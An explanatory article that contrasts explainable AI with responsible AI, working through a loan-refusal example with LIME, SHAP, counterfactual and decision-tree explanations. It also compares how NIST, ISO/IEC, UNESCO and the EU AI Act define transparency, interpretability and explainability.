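# Responsible AI and Explainable AI: How They Differ, and How Explainability Is Weighed Against Privacy, Safety and Security

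## What AI models are and why people ask for explanations

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the workings or outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Responsible AI is the broader practice of designing, deploying and overseeing AI under a set of principles, including fairness, privacy, safety, accountability and explainability. The two terms often appear together in company policies, regulations and survey articles, and readers often confuse them. However, a system can be explainable without meeting the other principles of responsible AI. An explanation may help one person but expose another, or a lender may clearly explain a decision that it should not have made.

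### Models and systems

A model is a function that turns inputs into an output. A lender using a simple model might refuse a loan if the applicant's monthly income is below 2,000 and their debts exceed 10,000, or if they missed two payments in the last year. The lender would refuse someone with an income of 1,800, debts of 12,000 and no missed payments because she meets the first condition.

A credit manager could write that rule from experience, but a trained model is built from data. Developers collect the records of past borrowers, including who repaid, and a program searches for the settings that best reproduce those records. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the type of model, the learning procedure and the data, but not normally the numerical values the procedure arrives at.

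A neural network could do the lender's job with the same three figures. It multiplies each figure by a weight, adds the results, passes the sums through a simple curve and repeats this over several layers until it produces one number, such as a risk score between 0 and 1, with refusal above 0.5. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps so that the scores move closer to what past borrowers did. Even a small network with three inputs and two layers of twenty units has 521 adjustable numbers, and no single one need correspond to a threshold like 2,000.

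A model trained on data can still be simple enough to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a list of three if-then rules that predicts whether the police will arrest someone again after release, using only age and the number of past crimes. A program called CORELS found the list by searching data, though it looks like a rule of thumb. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and that takes in more than 130 factors. The lender's rule could also have come from such a search, and a reader could not tell from the card.

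Besides the model, the AI system includes the data, the screen where a clerk types the figures, the staff who act on the output and the complaints procedure. These other parts cause some refusals. Rudin calculates that if 1% of the entries on a 130-factor form are mistyped, more than half of the forms will contain an error (about 73% if the errors are independent). When a refusal results from a clerk typing 1,800 instead of 2,800, studying the rule alone will not explain it.

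### Two causes of a black box

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. According to Rudin, this happens either because the function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. The lender's rule is simple, but it is a black box to the applicant because it is kept in a locked drawer. The network is a black box even to the people who built it. They can print out all 521 numbers, but the numbers interact, and Zednik considers it almost impossible to understand or predict from such values how a given input becomes a given output.

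The remedies for secrecy and complexity differ too, because publishing a model ends the secrecy but doesn't make the model any simpler. Owners also have reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to the model's complexity. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists trade secrets, other people's privacy and the risk that applicants will game the system.

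Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, Zednik treats opacity as always relative to a person. A system is opaque to someone at a particular time when they do not know the elements that matter for explaining it. A software engineer may want an explanation in terms of weights or internal patterns, but neither would help a loan applicant.

### Who asks for an explanation

The applicant has the most at stake and usually the least information. Wachter and colleagues separate three things she may want: to understand the refusal, to contest it, and to learn what would change the result next time. The last two require different facts. If the lender's file shows debts of 12,000 because it still includes a loan she has repaid, she needs to see the debt figure used in the decision. If the file is right, she needs to know how much debt to clear.

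The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's output. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes an officer who wants to check that the recommendation for a particular person is sound. In a larger bank, a teller may enter the data while a back-office employee makes the decision. The teller then needs to know little more than what the fields mean.

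Developers mostly want explanations so they can find faults in a model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of the test data. Judged by that score alone, the model would have seemed acceptable, but explanations of individual outputs showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

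Auditors and regulators need the pattern across thousands of decisions more than the reason for any one of them. An auditor examines a particular lender's system, perhaps at the lender's request. A regulator checks whether the system complies with the law, and Zednik mentions data privacy, discrimination and fraud as likely subjects. Even a good explanation of a single refusal cannot show whether the network turns down people from one district more often than their repayment records warrant. Zednik also includes the past borrowers whose records trained the model, even though they need not ask for anything.

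*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) argues that lists of roles like this one are too coarse to settle what a given person needs, which depends on what she knows and what she is trying to do. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds managers, who use explanations to justify a system's outputs to customers, though customers may want explanations for other reasons. The interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that, at the time, explanations of individual predictions went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists, rather than to people like the applicant. The engineers and data scientists used them to check models before release.

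### Explaining one refusal after the fact

Explaining a decision made with the rule on the card takes no special technique, because anyone can compare 1,800 and 12,000 with the rule and see which condition the applicant met. Suppose the lender has replaced the rule with the network, which gives her a score of 0.80, well above the cut-off of 0.5. (The scores here are illustrative.) The lender now needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) write that most XAI techniques are of this kind, and warn that such an explanation may not follow the true rationale of the prediction.

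One family of methods scores the importance of each input. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs each through the network and fits a simple formula to the scores, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. In symbols, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

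where $f$ is the network, $L$ is the misfit between $f$ and $g$, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to the applicant's file $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. For this applicant the formula might be that each extra 100 of monthly income lowers the score by 0.12 and each extra 1,000 of debt raises it by 0.12. The fit is only local. Stretch the same formula to a monthly income of 4,000 and it gives a score of −1.84, which is impossible. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is highly non-linear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful formula of this type to find.

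SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) also gives each input a number, but the numbers must add up to the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the calculation from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

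Here $F$ is the set of inputs and $f(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in $S$ take the applicant's values. Lundberg and Lee use the average prediction as the baseline, but this example uses a single typical applicant to keep the arithmetic short. That person has an income of 2,500, debts of 5,000, no missed payments and a score of 0.10. Substituting only the refused applicant's income raises the score to 0.30, substituting only her debts raises it to 0.20, and substituting both raises it to 0.80. Income therefore adds 0.20 if it goes in first and 0.60 if it goes in after debts, an average of 0.40. Debts add 0.10 if they go in first and 0.50 if they go in after income, an average of 0.30. Missed payments add zero, so the baseline and the contributions sum to 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.80.

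Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that add up contributions in this way, only this division meets three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the contributions add up to the whole gap. The baseline from which the gap is measured still has to be chosen. If the typical applicant also had debts of 12,000, the baseline would be 0.20, and income would get the whole remaining 0.60 and debts nothing, even though the network and its refusal would be the same.

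A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the result, instead of giving scores. Wachter and colleagues illustrate it with a person who earned £30,000 a year and would have got the loan at £45,000. The refused applicant might learn that the lender would have accepted her if her monthly income had been 250 higher, at 2,050, or her debts 2,500 lower, at 9,500. Nobody has to examine the network's internal workings to tell her this, which Wachter and colleagues see as the method's main attraction. Which change is smaller depends on how one compares income with debt, and they suggest offering several counterfactuals rather than looking for the single nearest one. Each holds only if everything else stays the same. If she pays her debts down to 9,500 but misses two instalments on the way, the lender may refuse her again.

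The lender can also point to similar past cases. In an example from Arya and colleagues, an algorithm called ProtoDash selects earlier applicants who resemble the present one and got the same result, for the loan officer to review. For this refusal, the officer might see three rejected applicants with incomes near 1,800 and debts above 11,000. The officer still has to work out what the cases have in common, and could get it wrong. If all three happened to rent their homes, the officer might think renting was the reason, although the network never received that information.

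None of these methods shows an auditor the whole model. For that, Arya and colleagues suggest a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs across many applicants. The surrogate might resemble the rule on the card, but it would still be a separate model and could disagree with the network on some applicants.

### DARPA's programme and the lists of principles

Researchers were working on explaining computers' conclusions before the field was called explainable AI (XAI). *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation to van Lent and colleagues in 2004, and ties its later popularity to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016, with David Gunning as programme manager. The call presented the difficulty of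 explaining AI as partly a result of AI's success. Early systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and broke down in messy conditions. Later models, which learned from data, worked better but were harder to explain. DARPA had in mind users such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether a recommendation deserves further investigation.

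DARPA planned its Explainable AI program in 2015 and ran the research for four years from 2017 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). Eleven teams built explainable systems and another studied the psychology of explanation. The agency chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people would understand through effective explanations (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). Its strategies included both post-hoc methods and models that people can read directly, so "explainable" covered both from the start.

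In the same years, companies, researchers and governments began to publish principles for AI. The Partnership on AI, founded by large technology companies, issued its tenets in 2016. The Asilomar principles followed in 2017, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own in 2019. The lists included making AI understandable to people, alongside safety and privacy. Explainability was now both a research field and a principle that AI was expected to meet. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 works, links the two in its subtitle, which ends "toward Responsible AI". The survey treats explainability as one of several principles, though among the most crucial, but a reader who sees only the title could easily conclude that using AI responsibly is mostly a matter of explaining the model.

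## What transparency, interpretability and explainability mean

A bank that calls its credit model transparent may mean that a clerk can work out any applicant's score on paper, or only that the bank's website has a document about the model. Writers on AI use "interpretable" and "explainable" just as loosely. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describe the field's terms as inconsistent in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (ISO/IEC, 2025), and use "explainability" as an umbrella term for the methods they describe. The umbrella term works for a catalogue of methods, but it doesn't help someone judge whether a lender has kept a promise to be transparent.

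### Transparency as a property of the model

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if a person can understand it by itself. The opposite is a black box. The lender's rule about income and debts is transparent in this sense, even if the lender keeps it secret.

"Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI" defines interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer, which comes from the model's design. It defines explainability as an active property that covers any action or procedure meant to clarify what the model does internally, so developers can add it later. For example, a lender that runs LIME on its neural network makes the network more explainable but no more interpretable.

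Their definition of explainability adapts the Cambridge Dictionary's definition of an explanation as the details or reasons that someone gives to make something clear. They replace "someone" with the model and add an audience, because the audience determines which details are useful and whether the result is clear. Explainability then consists of "the details and reasons a model gives" so that a particular audience can easily understand how it works. By this definition, a printout of weights might explain the network to an engineer but not to the refused applicant.

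The wording has two weaknesses. First, it refers to reasons that "a model gives", but a neural network doesn't give reasons. With LIME or SHAP, a separate program produces them. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count such methods as explainability, so the phrase has to cover reasons that someone else extracts from the model. Second, they call interpretability passive, but shortly afterwards define it as the ability to explain or provide meaning in terms a human can understand. That sounds active, so people can cite the same survey for either version.

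### Three grades of transparent model

Models of very different sizes can count as transparent, so Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish three grades of transparency: simulatable, decomposable and algorithmically transparent. They credit these grades to the computer scientist Zachary Lipton.

Suppose the lender uses a points card. Every applicant starts with 20 points, gains 1 for each full 100 of monthly income, and loses 2 for each full 1,000 of debt and 5 for each missed payment. The lender accepts anyone with at least 20 points. The refused applicant, with an income of 1,800, debts of 12,000 and no missed payments, scores 20 + 18 − 24 = 14 points.

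This card is simulatable because a person can do the whole calculation in their head and think about the model as a whole. Size matters more than the type of model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues don't count a system as simulatable if it has too many rules, even simple ones, but they do count a neural network with a single perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold, which is nearly what the points card does.

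Now suppose the card has 400 lines. Each line is still plain, such as a deduction for moving house twice in three years, but nobody can hold the whole card in mind. The model is no longer simulatable, though it may still be decomposable, meaning a person can understand every input, parameter and calculation without extra tools.

Decomposability depends on whether people can understand a model's inputs as well as its arithmetic. Developers often rescale their data before training. If the average income is 2,400 and the standard deviation is 500, an income of 1,800 becomes −1.2, and a line that awards points for that number means little to a loan officer. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that such preparation can change what an input means. The problem is greater in image recognition, because the inputs are pixels and a single pixel has no meaning to a person, even in a model that only multiplies and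 adds.

They also point out that related inputs make the weights of a linear model hard to interpret. If the card scored both income and rent, and people with higher incomes paid higher rents, the points for income might partly reflect the effect of rent. The card would still show exactly what the lender computes, but it would be a poor guide to how much income matters.

Algorithmic transparency is the weakest grade. The user must be able to understand the process that leads from input to output, and mathematical analysis must be able to explore the model fully. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give linear models as their example, and their reason concerns training. One common way to fit a linear model is to look for the weights $w$ that make the total squared error on past borrowers as small as possible:

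$$E(w)=\sum_j (y_j-w\cdot x_j)^2$$

Here $x_j$ holds the figures for borrower $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if that person failed to repay and 0 otherwise. The plot of $E$ against the weights is a single bowl with no second valley where training could get stuck, so an analyst can work out where training will end.

A neural network has no such guarantee. Swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. The lender's network has two layers of twenty units, so any setting of its 521 numbers has 20! × 20! (about 6 × 10³⁶) rearrangements that behave identically. Developers can't check every possible setting, so they search approximately, usually with stochastic gradient descent.

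Barredo Arrieta and colleagues nest the grades, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. This holds for the points card, but not for every model. Anyone can apply the rule "refuse if component 7 exceeds 0.3", yet the rule isn't decomposable if nobody knows what component 7 measures. A developer might also find a short, readable list of rules through a random search that can't be analyzed. Whether that list is algorithmically transparent depends on whether the term refers to the process that applies the rules or the one that found them, and the survey's account mixes the two.

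### Transparency as information that people receive

Official documents mostly use "transparency" in a different sense. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, knowingly or not. This information can concern design decisions, training data, the model's structure, its intended uses, and who decided to deploy it and when. NIST doesn't require the model's structure to be simple.

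ISO and IEC likewise define a system as transparent if "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". This definition comes from their 2022 vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and *ISO IEC DTS 6254*, a 2025 draft of their specification on explainability, repeats it. ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), also describes transparency as stakeholders receiving relevant information.

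The verbs "make available", "communicate" and "receive" have different requirements. A lender makes information available by putting a file on its website, even if nobody opens it. To communicate the information, the lender has to address somebody, such as a loan applicant, and she receives it only if it reaches her. None of the three verbs requires the applicant to understand the information.

The taxonomy shows how much a lender could disclose. It has separate parts for a system's social and environmental context, the system as a whole, the model and the datasets. The headings include precluded uses, risk management, computing hardware, labour practices and the origin of the data. Access to a system's internal elements is one of several dozen headings.

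UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) comes closer to the applicant's concerns. Under paragraph 39, transparency aims to give each audience suitable information so that they can understand and trust a system. This may include the factors behind a particular decision and, where a system seriously threatens human rights, the code or datasets. Paragraph 40 defines explainability as "making intelligible and providing insight into the outcome of AI systems". Under the same paragraph, people should also be able to understand the input, the output and how each building block of the algorithm contributes, which is close to decomposability.

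Under the same paragraph, if a decision affects someone in a way that is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk, it must come with a meaningful explanation for the outcome to count as transparent. A lender could therefore publish everything that paragraph 39 mentions and still fail the test in paragraph 40. A loan refusal is reversible if the applicant can reapply next month, but not if she loses the house she was buying.

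Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act treats explainability as part of transparency. It calls for people to develop and use AI systems in a way that allows suitable traceability and explainability. They should also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, inform organisations that deploy a system about its capabilities and limits, and inform the people it affects about their rights. A lender could do some of these things and neglect others. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they don't impose duties of their own.

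NIST may still change its definitions. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies that use the framework, the White House ordered a revision in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but NIST had not published version 1.1 by March 2026. NIST's website still shows the 2023 definitions, under a banner saying a revision is in progress. In other work, the agency has continued to use transparency to mean disclosure. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* describes draft templates for public documents about datasets and models, which are open for comment until 16 September 2026. NIST argues that standard documentation can improve transparency.

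### How NIST and researchers divide "how" and "why"

NIST also distinguishes the three terms by the questions they can answer: what happened in the system (transparency), how the system reached a decision (explainability), and why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user (interpretability). It defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of an output in the context of the system's purpose.

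Suppose the neural network assessed the same refused applicant. What happened is that the system received her figures, returned a score of 0.80 and refused her. A description of the layers and weights would show how the network calculated the score. To understand why she was refused, she would need to know that 0.80 means a high risk of not repaying, mainly because her debts are large for her income.

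Many researchers assign the questions the other way round. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes a common scheme for describing explanation methods, identifies a line of work in which interpretation concerns how a model operates and explanation concerns why it produced a particular result.

Because of this disagreement, two auditors could agree on every fact about the lender and still give opposite answers about whether its system is explainable or interpretable. Suppose the lender keeps its network and sends the applicant a clear letter with the main reasons for her refusal. Under NIST's definitions, the lender has dealt with interpretability, because she knows why she was refused, but not with explainability, because nobody has described how the network works. Under the definitions used by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, the network is explainable, because the letter gives reasons suited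 to its audience, but it isn't interpretable.

The argument about how the two words relate is older than this clash over questions. Zhong describes three positions:

- Interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, and a model whose mechanism people can see can explain its outputs by default.
- An explainable model is interpretable by default, but an interpretable model may not yield a valid explanation. Researchers who take this view often want explanations to identify causes.
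- The two words are interchangeable.

On the first view, interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, and "by default" suggests that it is also enough. Researchers who demand valid explanations can accept the first claim and reject the second. They might argue that anyone can see the points card deducts 2 points per 1,000 of debt, but that this doesn't establish that debt causes people to default. The training data may only show that the two go together.

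Post-hoc methods fit badly with either view. If only interpretable models can be explainable, then LIME cannot explain a neural network, even though it was designed to. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing a model to be explainable without being interpretable.

Mumuni and Mumuni distinguish between interpretable and explainable models but use the two terms interchangeably, as is common in the literature. They describe a model as interpretable if people can see or work out its mechanism, and as explainable if it can provide explicit descriptions, such as logical rules or answers to questions. Using the terms loosely causes few problems in a survey of methods, because each method comes with its own description, whereas a contract or regulation usually gives the term without one.

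Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can draw a meaningful understanding from something, such as a model or an account of it, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an outcome understandable. By these definitions, an analyst at the bank interprets the network and sends the applicant a letter explaining the outcome, which the applicant then has to interpret. Zhong stresses that giving an account doesn't guarantee that the recipient will understand it, so someone has to check whether they do.

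### Reasons the model did not use

The published ISO/IEC specification defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Like Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, this one depends on the audience. Because it refers to reasons, it is also closer to NIST's "why" than to NIST's "how".

The 2025 draft counts both rationales and justifications as reasons. A rationale is information on which the system based its decision, while a justification is information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it actually affected the system. An explanation expresses either of these in a form that humans can understand.

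Under that definition, the lender could run the neural network, refuse the applicant and then write that people with incomes below 2,000 and debts above 10,000 do not qualify. The old rule on the card is sufficient for a refusal, but it may have nothing to do with how the network arrived at 0.80. The letter would then be an explanation in the draft's sense without being a faithful one. The draft also defines a measure called behavioural accuracy, but this compares the outcomes an explanation leads to with the system's actual decisions, so the old rule could do well on it by refusing the same people.

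"Justification" also has a weaker meaning in the draft than in ordinary speech, where a lender justifies a refusal by showing that it was right or lawful. A rule that turns down everyone over 60 would be sufficient for choosing a refusal, but it could still be illegal.

The table sets the definitions side by side.

| Source | Transparency | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | A person can understand the model by itself | How far the model makes sense to an observer | Details and reasons that make the model's working clear to a given audience |
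| NIST | Information about the system and its outputs is available ("what happened") | The meaning of an output in light of the system's purpose ("why") | A representation of the system's mechanisms ("how") |
| UNESCO | Each audience gets suitable information; for lasting effects, also an explanation | No definition in paragraphs 39 and 40 | Intelligible outcomes, inputs and building blocks |
| EU AI Act, recital 27 | Traceability, explainability, notice that AI is in use, and information about limits and rights | No definition | A part of transparency |
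| ISO/IEC 22989 and 12792 | Stakeholders receive appropriate or relevant information | Not covered here | Not covered here |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | As in 22989 (in the draft) | In the draft, only "intrinsic interpretability": the model holds its criteria in an intelligible form | An audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour |
| Zhong | No separate definition | How far an observer can draw meaning from a model or account | Capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to be understood |

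### Four lenders

The transparency column covers two meanings. For Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, transparency is a property of a model, whether or not anyone outside the bank ever sees the model. For NIST and the standards bodies, it depends on what an organisation makes known. "Disclosure" is a clearer word for the second meaning, and it leaves "transparent" free for models that people can understand directly. The phrase "algorithmic transparency" is also used in both ways. It can refer to a property of a model, such as the shape of its error surface, but in journalism and public policy it usually means letting people see which factors influence an algorithm's decisions.

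A model can have either feature without the other. Consider four lenders who all refuse the same applicant.

The first lender publishes its points card, so the applicant can add up her points and see that she has 14, which is 6 too few. If the lender has recorded a debt that she has already repaid, she can find the mistake. If the figures are right, she can work out that bringing her debts just below 10,000 would have got her the loan, because she would have lost 18 points instead of 24. She still can't tell where the deductions came from or how often the card is wrong unless the lender discloses that too.

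The second lender uses the same card but keeps it secret. The model is still simulatable, and the lender's staff understand it fully, but the applicant knows only that she failed. The ISO/IEC draft calls such a model a closed box, meaning that outsiders can get only its outputs. The lender could fix this by giving applicants a copy of the card.

A third lender publishes all 521 numbers in its neural network. The draft calls this an opaque box, because the model doesn't hold its criteria in an intelligible form. It adds that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, and 521 are already too many for a person to follow. But because the numbers are public, a friend of the applicant who is good with spreadsheets could enter the weights, carry out the 480 multiplications and confirm the score of 0.80. The friend could also try other figures and find that a monthly income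 of 2,050 would have been enough. A researcher could feed in thousands of invented applicants and look for groups that do badly. None of this is possible with the secret points card, so here a published opaque model serves the applicant better than a secret transparent one.

The fourth lender keeps its network secret, which makes it both closed and opaque. The lender can still disclose its purpose in using the system, where the data came from, how the system performed in tests and who handles complaints. The applicant might learn all of this and still not know why she was refused.

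The draft lists "black box" as an alternative name for both closed and opaque boxes, so the term covers both of Rudin's causes, secrecy and complexity. Explanation is a separate matter, since any of the four lenders could send the applicant a counterfactual explanation. If the model were secret, though, she would have to trust the lender's figures.

### When a policy uses one word for both

Suppose a law requires lenders to be "transparent about automated decisions" and says no more. The lender with the secret network publishes a 90-page file describing the model type, the settings its developers chose before training, the hardware, the origin of the data and the carbon footprint. The file is accurate, and most of it corresponds to a heading in the ISO/IEC taxonomy. An auditor might find it useful, but the refused applicant cannot learn from it whether the lender used the right debt figure.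 If she complains, the lender can point to the file and say the information is available.

The disclosure definitions offer some protection against this. NIST asks for "meaningful transparency", with information suited to a person's role and knowledge, and the standards call for information that is appropriate or relevant. These qualifiers exclude a file that is useless to everyone. They are less effective against a file that is useful to an auditor but not to the applicant, because the lender initially decides what is appropriate and for whom. The lender has less discretion when a law specifies who must receive the information.

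Under the opposite reading of the same law, the lender with the secret points card complies. It can truthfully say that its model is transparent while telling the applicant nothing. A regulator that reads the law this way may also be too strict with other lenders. It might reject a neural network as opaque even though the law was meant to ensure that people know a computer assessed them and can have mistakes corrected, which a notice and a complaints desk could achieve. Rudin argues that lenders should prefer models people can read, but that is a separate question, and a law should not settle it by accident through an ambiguous word.

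Engineers face the same ambiguity when they have to comply. ISO and IEC intend their specification on explainability to help with legal requirements "labelled one way or another". That is a reasonable response to inconsistent laws. But a team that sees the word "transparency" in a law and turns to a catalogue of explainability methods may produce a chart of SHAP values when the law requires a notice. Even if the chart is correct, the applicant might still not know that a computer had assessed her.

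Lawmakers can avoid most of this by leaving the words "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" out of the duty. The law could require lenders to tell each refused applicant that they used an automated system, what figures they entered about the applicant, the main reasons the system actually relied on, and how to have an error corrected. A regulator could then read a sample of refusal letters, compare the figures and reasons with the lender's records, and ask some of the recipients whether they understood them.

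## Does a transparent model need no further explanation?

The lender that publishes its points card seems to have done everything a refused applicant could ask for. She can read the card and redo the sum, so a letter explaining the card looks superfluous. The argument behind this is short:

1. A person can understand a transparent model by examining it.
2. The purpose of an explanation is to make the model understood.
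3. The people who need an explanation can understand this particular model.

So they need nothing more than the model.

The conclusion follows if all three statements are true. The second is the easiest to overlook because it sounds like a definition. But an applicant may understand a model perfectly and still want to know something no model contains, such as whom to contact about a mistake.

### Rudin's case against a second model

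Rudin offers the best support for the argument that a transparent model needs no further explanation, though she defends a narrower claim. She writes that transparent models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". A lender using a neural network has to add something to explain it, usually a simpler second model that imitates the network, but a lender using a points card does not.

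Rudin argues that the second model must be wrong for some applicants. If it matched the network for every possible applicant, the lender could use it instead of the network. If it matches for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the refused applicant can't tell which group she is in.

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin describes a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from age and criminal history, without using race. In the data she has worked with, both are correlated with race. A second model could therefore reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule that someone will be arrested because they are black, even though the first model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. ProPublica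 fitted its own formula, which included race, to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS does not, beyond the correlation with age and criminal history. If COMPAS were a published list of three rules, anyone could check whether it used race.

A separate explanation method can mislead people even about a model they could have read themselves. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the example of a small tree with three inputs. Whenever the first input is 1, the output is 0.5, regardless of the other two. For one such case, the exact SHAP scores are 0 for the first input, −0.0625 for the second and −0.25 for the third. The arithmetic is right, since the scores add up to 0.5 minus the average output of 0.8125. But most readers would conclude that the first input played no part, even though it alone determined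 the output.

However, Rudin's argument applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model, and some don't. If the lender enters a monthly income of 2,050 into the network and the network accepts, then "you would have been accepted with an income of 2,050" is true of the network. The statement leaves a great deal out, but it isn't an approximation. Rudin's claim that "explanations must be wrong" is too strong, because an explanation can be exactly right about one decision without reproducing every other decision.

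Her case also depends on readable models predicting about as well as unreadable ones. Otherwise, the lender would have a reason to use the unreadable model. Rudin finds that there is often no significant difference in performance when the data consists of meaningful quantities, such as income and debts. Her main evidence is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models and correcting the data errors this revealed led to larger gains, and the most accurate predictors were small models with meaningful inputs. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where neural networks perform much better than other models.

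### Unnecessary steps in a decision tree

A decision tree is the textbook example of a transparent model. It applies a series of tests, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches a prediction. People usually explain a decision by listing the tests along its path.

The lender could turn the rule on its card into a tree that tests missed payments first, then income, then debts. The refused applicant's path would be "fewer than two missed payments, income below 2,000, debts above 10,000, refuse". Every step is accurate, but the first is irrelevant, because the lender would have refused anyone with her income and debts, whatever their payment record. If the lender copies the path into a letter, she may think that paying on time counted against her. Testing income first would remove the irrelevant step from her letter, but an applicant with a good income and two missed payments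 would then read that his income was at least 2,000, although the missed payments alone were enough for a refusal.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call this redundancy and define it precisely. Let $\kappa$ be the model, $v$ the case and $c$ the model's answer. A set of inputs $S$ is sufficient for the answer if

$$\forall x:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in S}(x_i=v_i)\Bigr]\rightarrow \kappa(x)=c$$

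Fixing the inputs in $S$ at their values in this case guarantees the same answer, whatever the other inputs are. If removing any one input from $S$ would break this guarantee, $S$ is an irreducible explanation. A path is redundant if it tests more inputs than such an explanation needs.

Their clearest example comes from a published tree that sorts tic-tac-toe boards into two classes, 0 and 1. The tree was produced by OSDT ("optimal sparse decision trees"), a program that is meant to produce trees people can interpret and that penalises both errors and tree size. Each test checks whether there is an x in a particular square. One path leads to class 1 after five tests: no x in the centre ($x_1=0$), none at top left ($x_2=0$), one at bottom right ($x_3=1$), none at bottom left ($x_4=0$) and one at top right ($x_5=1$).

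Izza and colleagues then hold $x_3=1$ and $x_5=1$ fixed and try all eight combinations of the other three squares. The answer is class 1 every time, so three of the five tests on the path (60%) make no difference. Six of the tree's eight paths contain at least one unnecessary test.

A better learning program would not solve this. If a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs, any tree that applies this policy correctly has to check the signs one after another, in some order. An applicant who has only the last sign on the list gets a path with ten tests, although the tenth alone was enough for a refusal. Izza and colleagues prove that for a rule of this kind with $m$ inputs, every correct tree has a path with $m$ tests where one input is enough to explain the decision, so the path can be longer than the explanation by any factor. They also prove that trees with no redundancy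 can represent only a very restricted class of functions.

To find out how common the problem is in practice, the researchers trained trees on 67 public datasets using Interpretable AI, a program designed to produce readable trees, and Incremental Tree Induction, a well-known general tree learner. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant with the first program and 46.9% with the second, but the share varied widely. A tree for recognising handwritten digits had no redundant paths, while in a tree for lending data 73% of the paths were redundant, and on average a quarter of the inputs on those paths were unnecessary. The researchers also checked 24 trees printed as illustrations in textbooks and papers, and all of them had at least one redundant path.

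A program can easily remove the redundancy. It takes one input on the path, lets it have any value, and looks for a route through the tree to a different answer. It drops the input if there is no such route and keeps it otherwise, then moves on to the next. On the tic-tac-toe path, freeing the centre, top-left and bottom-left squares never leads to class 0, but freeing either of the other two can. For the trees from Interpretable AI, removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds for training.

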